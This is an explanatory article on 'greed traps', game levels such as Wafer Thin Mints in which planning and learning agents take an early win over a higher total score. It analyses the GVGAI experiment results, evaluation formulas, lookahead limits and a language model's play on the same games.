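# Greed traps: when game-playing and learning agents take an immediate win over a higher total score

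## What is a greed trap?

A greed trap is a task in which taking an early reward, or an early win, prevents the player from getting a higher total. The small video game Wafer Thin Mints contains one. Each mint the player eats gives a point and the tenth kills the player, so the best possible score is nine. One version of the level also has an exit, and touching it immediately wins the game with the points collected so far. A player who goes straight to the exit wins with a low score, even though they could have eaten nine mints first.

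*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and the game, which is one of a set meant to expose the weaknesses of game-playing programs. When the researchers added the exit, far fewer of the programs reached nine points. The mints come from a scene in Monty Python's *The Meaning of Life*, according to *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

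### Agents, rewards and wins

The programs in these experiments are agents. An agent repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which can be zero or negative. An episode is one complete play, from the start state until a death, a win or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, r_0 + r_1 + r_2 and so on to the last step. Many learning methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but without one, a reward counts the same whether it comes early or late. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

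Video games usually have two measures of success. The score is the number of points the game counts up during play. The win condition is an event, such as touching an exit, that ends the episode and counts as a win. Most of the experiments on greed traps use the General Video Game AI framework, or GVGAI, which is both a piece of software and a competition in which agents play games they have not seen before. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the framework reports the winner and the score to the agent separately, and that the competition ranks entries on each game by how often they win, then by score, then by the length of the game. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026), which tests language models on the same framework, also treats the two separately. It tells the player to maximise cumulative reward and, where a game has a win condition,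 to satisfy that too. Anyone building an agent therefore has to decide how much weight to give a win relative to points.

Agents choose actions in two main ways. A planning agent needs no training. Before each action, it simulates future moves with a forward model, which computes the state an action would lead to. In GVGAI, the agent copies the current game state and tries out moves on the copy. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the game substitutes a move that does nothing, and if it takes longer, the organisers disqualify it.

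A learning agent improves its policy from the rewards it receives over many episodes. In the competition's learning track, it has no forward model and must learn by trial and error, according to *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018). Bontrager and colleagues point out that learning and planning agents still share a limit. Both can query the game only a limited number of times, the planner in the milliseconds it has to decide and the learner during its training run, so neither can examine every possible future and both have to set priorities.

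### The definition and its two forms

Anderson and colleagues note that many algorithms simplify by evaluating the effects of their actions over a limited stretch of the future, on the assumption that following the local rise in reward will lead to the highest total. To build a greed trap, a designer takes a game in which reward accumulates and places a small early reward that leads the player into "an action that will make a later, larger reward unattainable".

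Besides the greed trap, they name two others. In a smoothness trap, a good solution lies among many bad ones, so an agent misses it if it samples only some of the possible futures and concentrates on the regions that looked promising. In a generality trap, a rule that has held so far fails, as when nine mints are harmless and the tenth is not.

The greed traps in this literature take two forms, which differ in what makes the larger reward unattainable. In the first, taking a small early reward closes off a larger one while play continues. In DeceptiCoins, which Anderson and colleagues designed as a greed trap, the agent chooses between two paths that both end at a winning exit. One path has a few gold coins close by, and the other has more coins further along, where a short-sighted agent does not detect them. A wall closes behind the agent once it enters a path, so it cannot switch to the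 other.

SisterSaviour is a harsher trap of the same kind. A level contains three hostages and an enemy, and the player can defeat the enemy only after rescuing all three hostages. Killing a hostage gives two points and rescuing one gives one point, so killing always scores more in the short term. *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (Anderson, 2020), a doctoral thesis that expands on the 2018 paper, gives the enemy's value as 17 points. Killing all three hostages therefore brings six points and then a loss, while rescuing them and defeating the enemy brings 20.

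In the other form, the early prize is the win itself, which ends the episode before the agent can collect the remaining points. Anderson gives the example of Butterflies, an older GVGAI game. The player earns two points for each butterfly caught and wins when none are left. When a butterfly touches a cocoon, the cocoon opens and releases more butterflies, and the player loses if every cocoon opens. A player who catches everything as fast as possible scores about 20 to 30 points. A player who guards one last cocoon and lets the others open can score 50 to 60 and still win.

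The exit in Wafer Thin Mints is also a greed trap, and a clearer example, because the exit adds nothing to the score. It fits the 2018 definition only if the win counts as the "initial small reward". That stretches the definition slightly, because although the total score that comes with the win is small, the win itself is often what an agent's designer values most.

### Leaving now or leaving later

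A simple comparison shows what is wrong with the early win. Let S_now be the agent's score at the moment it could leave, S_later the score it would have after staying to collect more, and W whatever a win is worth in the agent's own accounting. Then the two courses of action return:

- leaving now: S_now + W
- staying, and leaving later: S_later + W

The value of winning, W, is the same whether the agent leaves now or later, so it cancels when the two totals are compared. The difference is S_later − S_now, which is positive whenever there are points still to collect. An agent that has eaten two mints can leave with 2 + W, or eat seven more and leave with 9 + W. As long as the exit will still be there, staying earns the agent seven more points, however highly it values winning. The competition's ranking rule also favors staying, because it ranks agents that have both won by score.

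The cancellation holds only if the exit stays open, staying carries no risk, and delay carries no penalty. If the exit closes, staying returns only S_later, so an agent should leave at once whenever W exceeds S_later. Anderson and colleagues mention that a *Super Mario Bros.* player who spends all their time collecting coins is likely to run out of time.

Risk has a stronger effect than one might expect. Suppose that staying brings a probability p of dying before the agent reaches the exit, and that death leaves it with a return of zero. Staying is then worth (1 − p)(S_later + W) on average, which beats leaving only if

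p < (S_later − S_now) / (S_later + W).

For the agent with two mints and seven to go, staying is sensible at any risk below about 37 percent if a win is worth 10 points. If a win is worth 1,000 points, the limit falls to about 0.7 percent. The size of W made no difference when staying was safe, but it largely determines the right choice when staying is risky. The extreme case is a competition that ranks wins strictly ahead of score, where any real chance of losing the win outweighs any number of points.

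Delay can also reduce the score, through a discount factor or a penalty for each step, and then the W on one side no longer equals the W on the other.

Wafer Thin Mints with the exit comes close to meeting all the conditions. The player wins by touching the exit at any point before the time limit, and the rules that Anderson and colleagues list include no penalty for taking longer. The only danger is the tenth mint, which an agent can avoid by counting. Bontrager and colleagues used a harder level, in which a waiter wanders about dropping mints at random and may drop one on the player's square. A player who is already full and has nowhere to go must then eat it, and loses the game and 20 points. With a waiter in the level, a player who heads for an exit early might be prudent rather than greedy.

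### Why a trap depends on the agent

Anderson and colleagues consider only games in which the player has full access to the current state and the rules. They argue that no such game could trap an agent with unlimited computation, because the agent would work out the expected outcome of every possible sequence of actions and pick the best. In Wafer Thin Mints, one of those sequences is to eat nine mints and then walk to the exit, which would score higher than any sequence in which the player leaves sooner.

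No real agent can do this for long games. GVGAI games like those in their study have six possible actions at each step, so there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten steps and more than three and a half quadrillion of twenty, and the agent has only 40 milliseconds. Some problems can be solved exactly without listing the sequences. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, finds the best policy when the model is known and the states and actions are few enough to put in a table. Otherwise an agent has to take shortcuts, such as looking only a few steps ahead, trying a sample of the possible moves, or using a rough formula to estimate how good a position is.

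Designers use such shortcuts because they usually work. A trap is a task on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a level that traps one agent can be harmless to another that uses a different shortcut. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a game is, at least in part, well defined only for a specific AI. They add that the better an agent becomes at exploiting the typical properties of games, the more susceptible it becomes to a game that lacks them.

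The argument about unlimited computation is sound, but it assumes that the agent knows the rules. A learning agent does not, and no amount of calculation will reveal a reward that it has never met and has no model to predict. The argument also assumes that the agent ranks outcomes by the same total as the observer. If its formula counts the win and ignores the points, leaving now and leaving later score the same, so even an agent that searches perfectly may leave with no mints because of a fault in what it is asked to maximise.

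A related idea appeared earlier in evolutionary search, where a genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by selecting and recombining the fitter ones. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, credits Goldberg with introducing the concept of deception and reproduces his three-bit example. The best string is 111, with a value of 30, but strings that start with 0 average 19 and strings that start with 1 average only 11. Strings with a 0 also have the higher average in the second position (17 against 13) and the third (16 against 14). Selection therefore favours the wrong bit in every position, and the search drifts towards 000, worth 28. Deb and Goldberg later analysed families of such "trap functions". Das and Whitley (1991) titled a paper *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*, but *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*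 disputes that claim on the ground that several independent factors make search difficult.

### How firm the categories are

The three traps are working labels, and researchers do not always apply them in the same way. Invest is the clearest example. In this game the player collects a few coins and can then give points to one of three bankers, who returns more after a delay. In the version in Anderson's thesis, one banker takes 7 points and returns 15 after 60 steps. The 2018 paper treats Invest as a kind of greed trap because the reward comes late. The thesis lists it under both greed traps and smoothness traps, since the player must also accept a lower score before getting a higher one. Both labels are accurate, because an agent that looks only 20 steps ahead would see the loss but not the return, and one that avoids any loss of points would never invest. Bontrager and colleagues reclassified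 four of the games under a new set of names.

| Game | Anderson and colleagues | Anderson | Bontrager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins | Greed | Greed, also listed under generality | Lack of hierarchical understanding |
| Invest | Greed (delayed reward) | Greed and smoothness | Delayed reward |
| Flower (a flower gains value as it grows) | Greed (delayed reward) | Greed | Delayed gratification |
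| Wafer Thin Mints | Generality, plus greed when there is an exit | Generality | Subverted generalisation |

Wafer Thin Mints with the exit deliberately combines two unrelated traps. The tenth mint still catches an agent that has generalised from the first nine, and the exit adds a greed trap. An agent can therefore miss the full score by eating one mint too many or by leaving before it has eaten enough.

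## How many agents took the exit when one was offered?

The main experiment on greed traps tested 36 planning agents on Wafer Thin Mints with and without an exit. Without the exit, 26 of them reached the full nine points at least once in ten runs, compared with only eight when the exit was available. The published results don't include a count of the agents that took the exit, so that number can only be inferred from the drop, part of which may have other causes.

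### How the experiment worked

Anderson and colleagues chose the agents from past entries to the GVGAI competition, looking for distinct algorithms and entries that had ranked well. Every agent had a forward model, so it could simulate eating a tenth mint and learn that this was fatal before doing it. The researchers ran each agent ten times on each of 11 levels from seven games, for a total of 360 runs per level and 3,960 overall. If the framework disqualified an agent, they reran it until they had ten valid results.

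Each level has a "rational path", a standard that an agent should meet only if it avoids the trap. In Wafer Thin Mints, the agent has to score nine points and then leave if there is an exit, or wait for the time limit if there isn't. The published tables count only the runs that met the standard, so they don't distinguish an agent that left with eight mints from one that left with none or one that died on the tenth.

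The standards are stricter in some games than in others. In Invest, the agent must make one investment that pays off and not lose the game. In SisterSaviour, the agent needs 20 points, the maximum for the level. A low total can therefore mean a stronger trap, a harder game or a stricter standard, so comparisons between games are rough. The comparison between the two versions of Wafer Thin Mints is the cleanest in the study, because the researchers made them to measure the effect of the exit.

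### What the exit changed

Successful runs fell from 235 of 360 (65 percent) without the exit to 48 of 360 (13 percent) with it. Most agents either coped with the exit completely or not at all.

| Successful runs without the exit | Number of agents | What happened with the exit |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 21 | 4 succeeded in all ten runs, 2 in three runs, 15 in none |
| One to nine | 5 | None succeeded |
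| None | 10 | 2 succeeded once each, 8 never did |

Four agents, IceLab, YoloBot, YBCriber and adrienctx, succeeded in every run on both levels. They account for 40 of the 48 successful runs. Two others, jaydee and roskvist, succeeded in three runs each.

The last two of the eight, HillClimber and simulatedAnnealing, succeeded once each with the exit and never without it. The exit may have helped them by letting them finish before they made a mistake. Without it, an agent that has eaten nine mints must avoid the rest until time runs out, and a clumsy agent is likely to eat a tenth. Of the 26 agents that could reach nine points without the exit, only the other six could still do so with it.

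Most agents did the same thing in nearly every run, so the 360 runs are much weaker evidence than 360 independent trials would be, and it is safer to count agents. The exit changed whether 22 agents ever reached nine points, and 20 of them reached it only without the exit. If the exit made no difference, a split at least that uneven would come up by chance about once in 8,000 experiments. That calculation treats the agents as independent, but names such as Catlinux, Catlinux3 and Catlinux4 suggest that some were versions of the same program. Even so, chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

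A second experiment covered 25 of the agents and reported 20 runs each. The agents succeeded in 337 of 500 runs without the exit (67 percent) and 83 of 500 with it (17 percent). The 20 runs appear to include the original ten, because Anderson and colleagues describe the experiment as "an additional 10" runs, and in every column except Invest no agent has fewer successes in the second table than in the first. The Invest exception is unexplained. IceLab succeeded in all ten runs of Invest in the first table but in only two of 20 in the second. If the original runs are included, the new runs alone gave 172 successes out of 250 without the exit and 41 with it. The same 25 agents had 165 and 42 successes the first time, so the effect was similar when repeated.

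The second table also sorts the agents by type of algorithm. Five used a genetic algorithm to improve their plans. These five succeeded in all 100 of their runs without the exit, but in only one with it. Three of the four agents that always passed the exit were portfolio agents, which pick an algorithm to suit the game, and the fourth, adrienctx, used tree search. But Return42, a portfolio agent that had also won the competition, went from 20 successes without the exit to none with it.

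An agent can win all ten runs on one level without having mastered the game. In later tests for his thesis, Anderson ran 21 agents 250 times each on Wafer Thin Mints, across five levels. adrienctx won 99.2 percent of its runs, but YoloBot won only 52.8 percent and Return42 only 43.6 percent. Anderson treats any win in these tests as a sign that the agent avoided the trap, which would make sense only if the levels had no early exit. An agent that moved at random never won, which also suggests that there was no exit. The 2018 figures therefore describe two particular levels, and the agents' record on the one without the exit was near-perfect partly because that level was easy.

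### The other games

The study's other games have different obstacles to a high score. The table gives the number of successful runs in both experiments.

| Level | What counted as success | First experiment, of 360 | Second experiment, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Taking the path with more coins | 116 | 192 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | Winning with at least 5 points | 79 | 95 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | Winning with at least 10 points | 138 | 206 |
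| DeceptiZelda 1 | Winning with at least 10 points | 4 | 10 |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | Completing the dangerous route | 13 | 14 |
| SisterSaviour | Scoring 20 points | 14 | 32 |
| Butterflies | Winning with more than 30 points | 158 | 202 |
| Flower | Scoring at least 30 points | 133 | 194 |
| Invest | Investing successfully without losing | 124 | 140 |
| Wafer Thin Mints, no exit | Scoring 9, then waiting for the time limit | 235 | 337 |
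| Wafer Thin Mints, exit | Scoring 9, then leaving | 48 | 83 |

Butterflies is the game most similar to the mints level with the exit, because the player also has to choose between an early win and a higher score. The researchers set the standard at more than 30 points, which requires the player to let over half the cocoons open and still win. Of the 36 agents, 32 met this standard at least once, but only Catlinux3 and AtheneAI met it every time.

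Both paths in the first level of DeceptiCoins end in a win, so the player doesn't have to choose between winning and scoring more. The other two levels add piranhas, which kill the player on contact. In the second, the player has to lure both piranhas down one path and escape by the other. The third has a simple route to the exit and a risky one with many more coins, but the piranhas cut off the way out if the player stays too long. A player can fail this level by leaving too early or by being too greedy for points.

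DeceptiZelda offers a choice between a quick, safe win and a dangerous route to a better result. On the first level, a key and a door to the player's right give one point each, and going through the door wins the game. In the other direction, a corridor with moving spiders leads to a second exit worth ten points. The second level uses the same map but removes the second exit and fills the corridor with coins, so the player has to collect them and return to the door. These were among the hardest levels in the study, with 4 and 13 successes, but they are poor evidence of greed because a spider kills the player on contact, and an agent that cannot reliably get past one may be right to take the safe door.

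In SisterSaviour, killing any hostage earns an early reward but leads to a loss. Only four agents reached 20 points: NovTea in six runs, mrtndwrd in four, and Return42 and IterativeDeepening in two each. The paper gives 14 points for the enemy, which would make a full rescue worth 17, so only the thesis's higher value fits the 20-point standard. Apart from ensembles, which combine the advice of several algorithms, only Return42 won the game in the thesis's later tests.

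### How rank depends on the game

Greedy Search came 33rd of the 36 agents overall, but it met the standard in nine out of ten runs on Butterflies, where first-placed IceLab met it in only two. Together, the ten highest-placed agents succeeded in 24 of their 100 Butterflies runs, while the ten ranked 24th to 33rd succeeded in 70 of theirs.

An agent that is slow to catch butterflies gives them time to reach the cocoons, so a weaker agent may score more points because it is bad at winning quickly. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it was more patient. Anderson and colleagues remark on the odd results for this game but do not explain them. A record of how many cocoons opened while the agent was standing guard, and how many while it was chasing butterflies elsewhere, would help to determine whether the extra points came from patience or slowness.

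Greedy Search also took the richer path in all ten runs of the first level of DeceptiCoins, which is surprising because the level was designed to catch greedy agents. It may have found that path by planning, but the level has only two paths and the richer one is on the right, so an agent that always turned right would get the same result. Greedy Search never succeeded on the two harder levels.

The researchers ordered the overall ranking first by the number of levels on which each agent had succeeded at least once, which rewards breadth over reliability. MH2015 came third because it had some success on eight levels, although it succeeded in only 31 of its 110 runs. YBCriber had 55 successful runs but came eighth because they were spread over only six levels.

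Even with that allowance, the order differs a good deal from the competition's. IceLab and MH2015 came first and third here, though neither had placed higher than tenth in the official rankings. maastCTS2, which usually finished in the competition's top five, came 15th. The choice of games explains only some of the difference, because the competition also uses a different ranking rule. Anderson and colleagues judge from their data that one could build a game to defeat any agent on the list.

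### Were the agents choosing to win?

Anderson and colleagues write that the drop in scores "seems to be" the result of a greed trap, with most of the agents "preferring to win the game outright, over accumulating more score". They watched what the agents did at the deceptive choices, but they do not report how many of the failed runs ended at the exit, or with how many mints.

An agent without any such preference can still reach the exit by chance and win. In Anderson's later tests on DeceptiCoins, an agent that moves at random won 63.2 percent of its runs, with the lowest average score of all 21 agents. An agent that simulates a single step ahead won 67.6 percent. A low-scoring win is therefore weak evidence that an agent prefers winning. The 2018 study had no random agent, so there is no baseline for how often random movement would reach the exit in Wafer Thin Mints.

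However, accident does not explain the results of the most reliable agents well. An agent that sometimes wandered into the exit should still have eaten nine mints first in some of its runs. In the second experiment, 16 agents succeeded in all 20 runs without the exit. With it, four still succeeded every time, one succeeded once and 11 never did. An agent with a 14 percent chance of success on each run would fail 20 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so something was stopping those 11 almost every time.

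Accidental exits could have that effect only if the exit was very easy to hit. An agent might start close to the exit, with the mints farther away than it looks ahead. With no points in view, it has no reason to prefer one direction, and it may touch the exit before it finds the first mint. Without an exit, the same wandering would eventually lead it to the mints.

On the level with the exit, an agent also has to leave after eating nine mints to meet the written definition of success. An agent that eats nine mints and then stands still would succeed on the level without an exit but fail on this one. If the researchers applied the definition strictly, some of the failures could be agents with no interest in winning, which is the opposite of the explanation they propose. The paper is unclear on this point, but its discussion describes the eight successful agents as those that achieved the maximum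 score, so the researchers may have counted only points.

Results on Butterflies also suggest that passing the exit on one level is not a sign of general patience. The four agents that always passed the exit succeeded in 9 of 40 runs on Butterflies, and YBCriber in none. If agents differed mainly in how willing they were to put off a win, those four should have done well there too. This doesn't refute the explanation, because Butterflies also calls for other skills, such as guarding a cocoon.

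The most direct way to separate these explanations is to vary what a win is worth in the agent's own evaluation. Setting that value to zero should restore many of the nine-point runs if the agent leaves early because it values the win, but should make little difference if it leaves by accident. For agents whose code is hard to alter, the designer could instead replace the exit with a door that ends the game without a win. An agent that still went through it every time would not be doing so to win.

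Moving the exit would also help distinguish agents that wander into it from planners that seek the win. A wandering agent should do gradually better as the exit gets further away. A planner that seeks the win should head for the exit only when it is within its lookahead, so its results should change sharply at that distance. The easiest improvement would be to record the score and time at the end of each run. That would show which agents left with two mints, which died on the tenth and which ate nine and stayed.

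A pull towards the win is still the most likely explanation for most of the 15 agents that went from ten successes to none. It explains why agents that could clearly eat nine mints and stop almost always failed, without assuming that the exit was in an unlucky position. The published counts do not prove this explanation for any single agent.

### A language model on the same games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the framework for language models. At each step the model reads a description of the rules, the available actions, its own position and a text-character map of the level, then names a move. It has no forward model, and the standard prompt leaves out earlier events in the game. In the paper's 2026 revision, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 118 games with two runs per level and won about 10 percent of its runs.

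The model won none of its runs on Wafer Thin Mints, but it won every run in a second row labeled "Waferthinmin". That row is probably the version with the exit, since the table cuts other long names short in the same way. If so, the model won only when the game had an exit.

This resembles the planners' behaviour, but the table does not show whether the model left mints behind. It lists only a composite score, not points, and that score averages four measures: the share of moves that had an effect, the number of steps, the reward and the win rate. Li and colleagues also rescale the reward between the lowest and highest totals that the model obtained on the same level, so if every run on a level ended with the same number of mints, whether nine or none, each would get a rescaled reward of zero. The efficiency column might have shown whether the model went straight to the exit, but it is zero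 for nearly every game in that half of the table.

The failure without the exit is also hard to interpret. A model that receives only the current state cannot count the mints it has eaten unless the state shows the total. The model may have died on the tenth mint because it had no record of the first nine, which would be a failure of memory.

Results on the other deceptive games also need careful reading. GPT-4o-mini won all its runs of DeceptiZelda, where the planners succeeded in only 4 and 13 of 360. But the planners had to complete the dangerous route to succeed, while the model could win through the safe door. GPT-4o-mini also won 80 percent of its Butterflies runs and 60 percent of its DeceptiCoins runs, again with no points reported.

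In SisterSaviour, by contrast, the 2018 rules let a player win only by rescuing all three hostages. The model won half its runs there, while the planners succeeded in 14 of 360. The written rules may have helped, since the model could learn from them what rescuing the hostages was for, while a planner has to discover the benefit by simulating far enough ahead. However, the model had at most ten runs, with two on each of up to five levels.

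GPT-4o-mini is also a poor guide to newer models. Li and colleagues compared nine models on six other games, none of them deceptive. In one, Escape, Gemini 3 Flash won 96 percent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini won 4 percent. The 2026 study *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* tested four small Qwen3 models on three maze games made for the study. The third maze awards points for keys and doors on the way to the goal, so it could show whether a model gives up points to finish sooner, but the study reports win rates, completion rates and response times, not scores. Neither study shows whether a newer model would eat nine mints before leaving.

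## Why does a planner that can simulate the game leave early?

A planning agent leaves early when it looks only a few steps ahead and values any win above any unfinished game. Its simulations are long enough to reach the exit but too short to complete a plan to eat nine mints and then leave. The agent therefore compares a win with no points against an unfinished game with a few points, and chooses the win. Both design choices are reasonable for an agent built for the GVGAI competition.

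### Why planners look only a few steps ahead

An agent has 40 milliseconds per move, and the forward model is slow. Soemers explains in *The General Video Game Agent ‘‘MaastCTS2’’* that each simulated step has to update every object in the game and check for collisions, while a simulated move in a board game may change only a few entries in an array. The agent must therefore choose its move after a small number of simulations, each only a few steps long. Soemers, Sironi and colleagues note in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024, first presented in 2016) that in some games the agent has time for fewer simulations than it has available actions.

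Many of these agents use Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It builds a tree of possible moves, plays random moves from the edge of the tree, and rates each move by the average value of the states its simulations end in. Among the sample agents that come with the framework, the MCTS agent looks ten steps ahead, and OLETS, a related agent that won the first competition in 2014, looks five (Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues, *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing*, 2019).

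Longer simulations can make an agent play worse, because it has time for fewer of them. In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) tried random simulations of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps on seven GVGAI games, and the shorter ones generally did better.

### Why planners put any win first

The competition ranks entries on each game by wins before score. The top ten receive points, which Perez-Liebana and colleagues list as 25 for first place, 18 for second, 15 for third and so on down to 1 for tenth. The entry with the most points across all the games wins the competition. Games last at most 2,000 steps, and running out of time usually counts as a loss, so an agent that builds up its score but never finishes will rank badly. Guerrero-Romero, Louis and Perez-Liebana observe in *Beyond Playing to Win* (2017) that general video game agents usually focus on winning and on maximising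 the score.

Most simulations stop before the game ends, so a planner needs an evaluation function, a formula that gives a value to whatever state the simulation has reached. Soemers and colleagues give the basic one that the framework's sample MCTS agents use:

- won: 10,000,000 + score
- lost: −10,000,000 + score
- still playing: score

With this formula, a win with no mints is worth 10,000,000 and an unfinished game with nine mints is worth 9. Points matter only when the planner compares two wins, two losses or two unfinished games.

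### Does this describe an agent that took the trap?

The agent maastCTS2 reached nine points in all ten runs without the exit and in none of the ten with it. Soemers wrote the agent, and the 2016 paper describes many of its techniques, but he kept adding features after the paper. In his post, he mentions the same value of −10,000,000 for a loss in the competition version. He doesn't restate the value of a win, but he says that simulated wins need no special treatment. The formula is therefore a good guide to how maastCTS2 valued the exit, though it doesn't fully describe the program.

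One of the paper's additions could have made the exit even more attractive. When a simulation ends with the same value it started with, the agent adds a bonus of up to 0.5 for moving closer to objects that seem useful. It keeps a weight for each type of object. After a simulated collision, it moves that weight towards the change in value that followed, at first covering 80 percent of the gap. Eating a mint changes the value by 1, so mints have a weight of about 1. Touching the exit changes it by about 10 million, so one simulated touch would raise the exit's weight to about 8 million.

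If the program followed these formulas literally, it would have been drawn to the exit from anywhere on the map, even from beyond its short lookahead, whenever its simulations found neither a mint nor a win. The paper did not test the agent on Wafer Thin Mints, so this is a prediction from the formulas, not an observed cause of the failures.

### A worked example

The constant of ten million makes the preference for winning look extreme, but a much milder formula has the same effect. Joppen and Fürnkranz rescale the score to lie between 0 and 1, divide it by three, and then add 0 if the game is lost, 1/3 if it is still going and 2/3 if it is won. In a game with scores from 0 to 9, each point is worth 1/27, and the values are:

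| State of the game | 0 points | 8 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.000 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| Still playing | 0.333 | 0.630 | 0.667 |
| Won | 0.667 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

A win with no points is worth more than an unfinished game with eight points and the same as one with nine. A win with nine points is worth the most, so the formula ranks the outcomes correctly once the game is over.

The effect of lookahead is easiest to see in a corridor. Suppose the exit is four squares to the agent's left and each of the nine squares to its right holds a mint. The planner checks every sequence of moves up to its lookahead, chooses the shorter of two equally good plans, and plans again after every step. Walking straight to the exit takes four steps. Eating all nine mints and then walking back to the exit takes 22.

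| Lookahead | What the planner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 steps | Eats every mint, since it cannot detect the exit | Nine points, but no guide back to the exit |
| 4 or 5 steps | Walks straight to the exit | Win with 0 points |
| 6 steps | Eats one mint and leaves | Win with 1 point |
| 10 steps | Eats five mints and leaves | Win with 5 points |
| 14 steps or more | Eats all nine mints and leaves | Win with 9 points |

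With a lookahead of four steps, the best unfinished state the planner can reach has four mints and is worth 0.481, so it takes the win, which is worth 0.667. With 22 steps, it finds the whole plan, worth 1.0, at the start and stays. In this corridor, 14 steps are enough because the planner can find a better plan after each mint it eats. With ten, it stops after the fifth mint because fetching a sixth and returning to the exit would take eleven steps.

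In a layout where the nearest mint was six squares away, fetching it and returning to the exit would take 16 steps, so the ten-step planner would leave with nothing. A planner can therefore score worse by looking further ahead, if the extra steps let it find the exit but not a route that fetches a mint first.

### How averaging makes the problem worse

The planner in the corridor checks every sequence, but MCTS samples sequences and averages their results. Even if its simulations are long enough to cover the whole plan, most will not follow that plan.

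Suppose the agent is next to the exit with no mints, so leaving is worth 0.667 every time, and each simulation of staying either completes the nine-mint plan, worth 1.0, or stops with two mints and the game unfinished, worth 0.407. Staying has the higher average only if more than about 44 percent of those simulations complete the plan. With the ten-million formula, staying has the higher average only if fewer than one in a million simulations fall short. An unfinished simulation lowers the average in the same way as a real risk of losing the win, even if the agent could return to the exit at any time.

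The two formulas rank almost all outcomes in the same order, but a planner that averages scores is also affected by the sizes of the gaps between them. A later version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) illustrates this with a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Any numbers assigned to the three outcomes also determine how many patients the treatment must heal to make up for one death.

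The proposed method counts how often one action leads to a better-ranked result than another, instead of comparing averages. That removes the arbitrary gaps, but a win with no points still ranks above an unfinished game with eight points, so the method would not by itself stop the planner from taking the exit early.

In Surround, another of their test games, the player can win at any time by taking a particular action, or keep moving to collect points while avoiding the trails on the board. After the researchers tuned the agents for each setting, every agent won every run, with average scores from about 10 to 85. Ordinary MCTS, using the formula with thirds, averaged between 62 and 81.

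A preference for winning therefore did not make those agents stop at once. In Surround the winning action is always one step away, so an agent can collect a few points and then win even within a short simulation. In Wafer Thin Mints the exit stays in one place, and each step towards a distant mint makes the later win harder to find. The comparison is only suggestive, because the games differ in other ways and the scores come from the best of 36 parameter settings.

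The success of YoloBot, one of the four agents that always passed the exit, also suggests that lookahead helps. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe YoloBot as designed mainly to maximise its win rate, so a lower priority on winning does not explain why it passed the exit. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that it begins with a search that always tries the most promising state next, and that in games without randomness it can continue this search over several moves until it finds an optimal solution. Such a search could find the whole plan before the agent commits itself, although Anderson and colleagues did not investigate why YoloBot succeeded.

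### Where the comparison goes wrong

When the exit stays open, the rule that a win matters more than any number of points still favours staying, because score separates two agents that both win. So in that case the rule doesn't explain why the planner leaves early.

A planner with a short lookahead leaves early because it compares a finished game with an unfinished one as if both scores were final. When waiting is safe, the agent can still win later, so both options include the value of winning, W, and it cancels. But the planner's simulations stop before that later win, so it compares S_now + W, the value of leaving at once, with S_seen, the highest score the simulations reach. It therefore leaves whenever W is larger than S_seen − S_now. In the formula with thirds, a win adds as much as nine mints, the most that the level can offer.

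The value of an unfinished state should reflect what the agent can still achieve from it. An agent that has eaten eight mints and has a safe route to the exit can still get at least a win with eight points, worth 0.963. The formula values this state at 0.630 because it treats the end of the simulation as the end of the game. An agent that estimated the future win could still rank wins first, but such an estimate is hard to make in an unfamiliar game.

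### When taking the first win is sensible

Sometimes the future win is uncertain. In the corridor, the planner that looks three steps ahead eats all nine mints and then has nothing to guide it back to the exit. If it never gets there, it ranks below an agent that left with no points. A planner that may not find its way back avoids this risk by taking a nearby win.

Enemies and random events can also make waiting dangerous. Soemers argues that an agent in a single-player game can very probably reach a win it has found, because no opponent can play to prevent it, though randomness means this is not certain. He uses this to explain why his search doesn't need to treat wins specially, but it is also a reason for the agent not to hurry to the win.

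In two-player games, an opponent can take the win away. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, considers a program that has found one move leading to a certain win and another leading to an unsettled position with a higher estimated value. Choosing the unsettled position is a mistake because it gives up the guaranteed win. To prevent this, Cohen-Solal compares positions first by whether the search has proved a win, and only then by their estimated value. A similar rule makes a GVGAI planner leave early, but here the rule is correct because there are no points worth risking the win to collect.

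Cohen-Solal also tests a depth heuristic, a reward that is larger for quick wins than for slow ones and penalises slow defeats less than quick ones. One reason is that a longer game gives a struggling player more chances to recover. Across nine board games, programs trained with one version of this reward won an average of 54.9 percent of their test matches, compared with 40.3 percent for programs trained only on whether they won or lost.

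Even there, rewarding speed was not always best. Three of the games, Othello, Amazons and Surakarta, have a natural final score, and the programs trained on that score won most often in all three. In Surakarta they won 68.9 percent of their matches, compared with 43.1 percent for the better of the two depth heuristics.

### The horizon effect in chess

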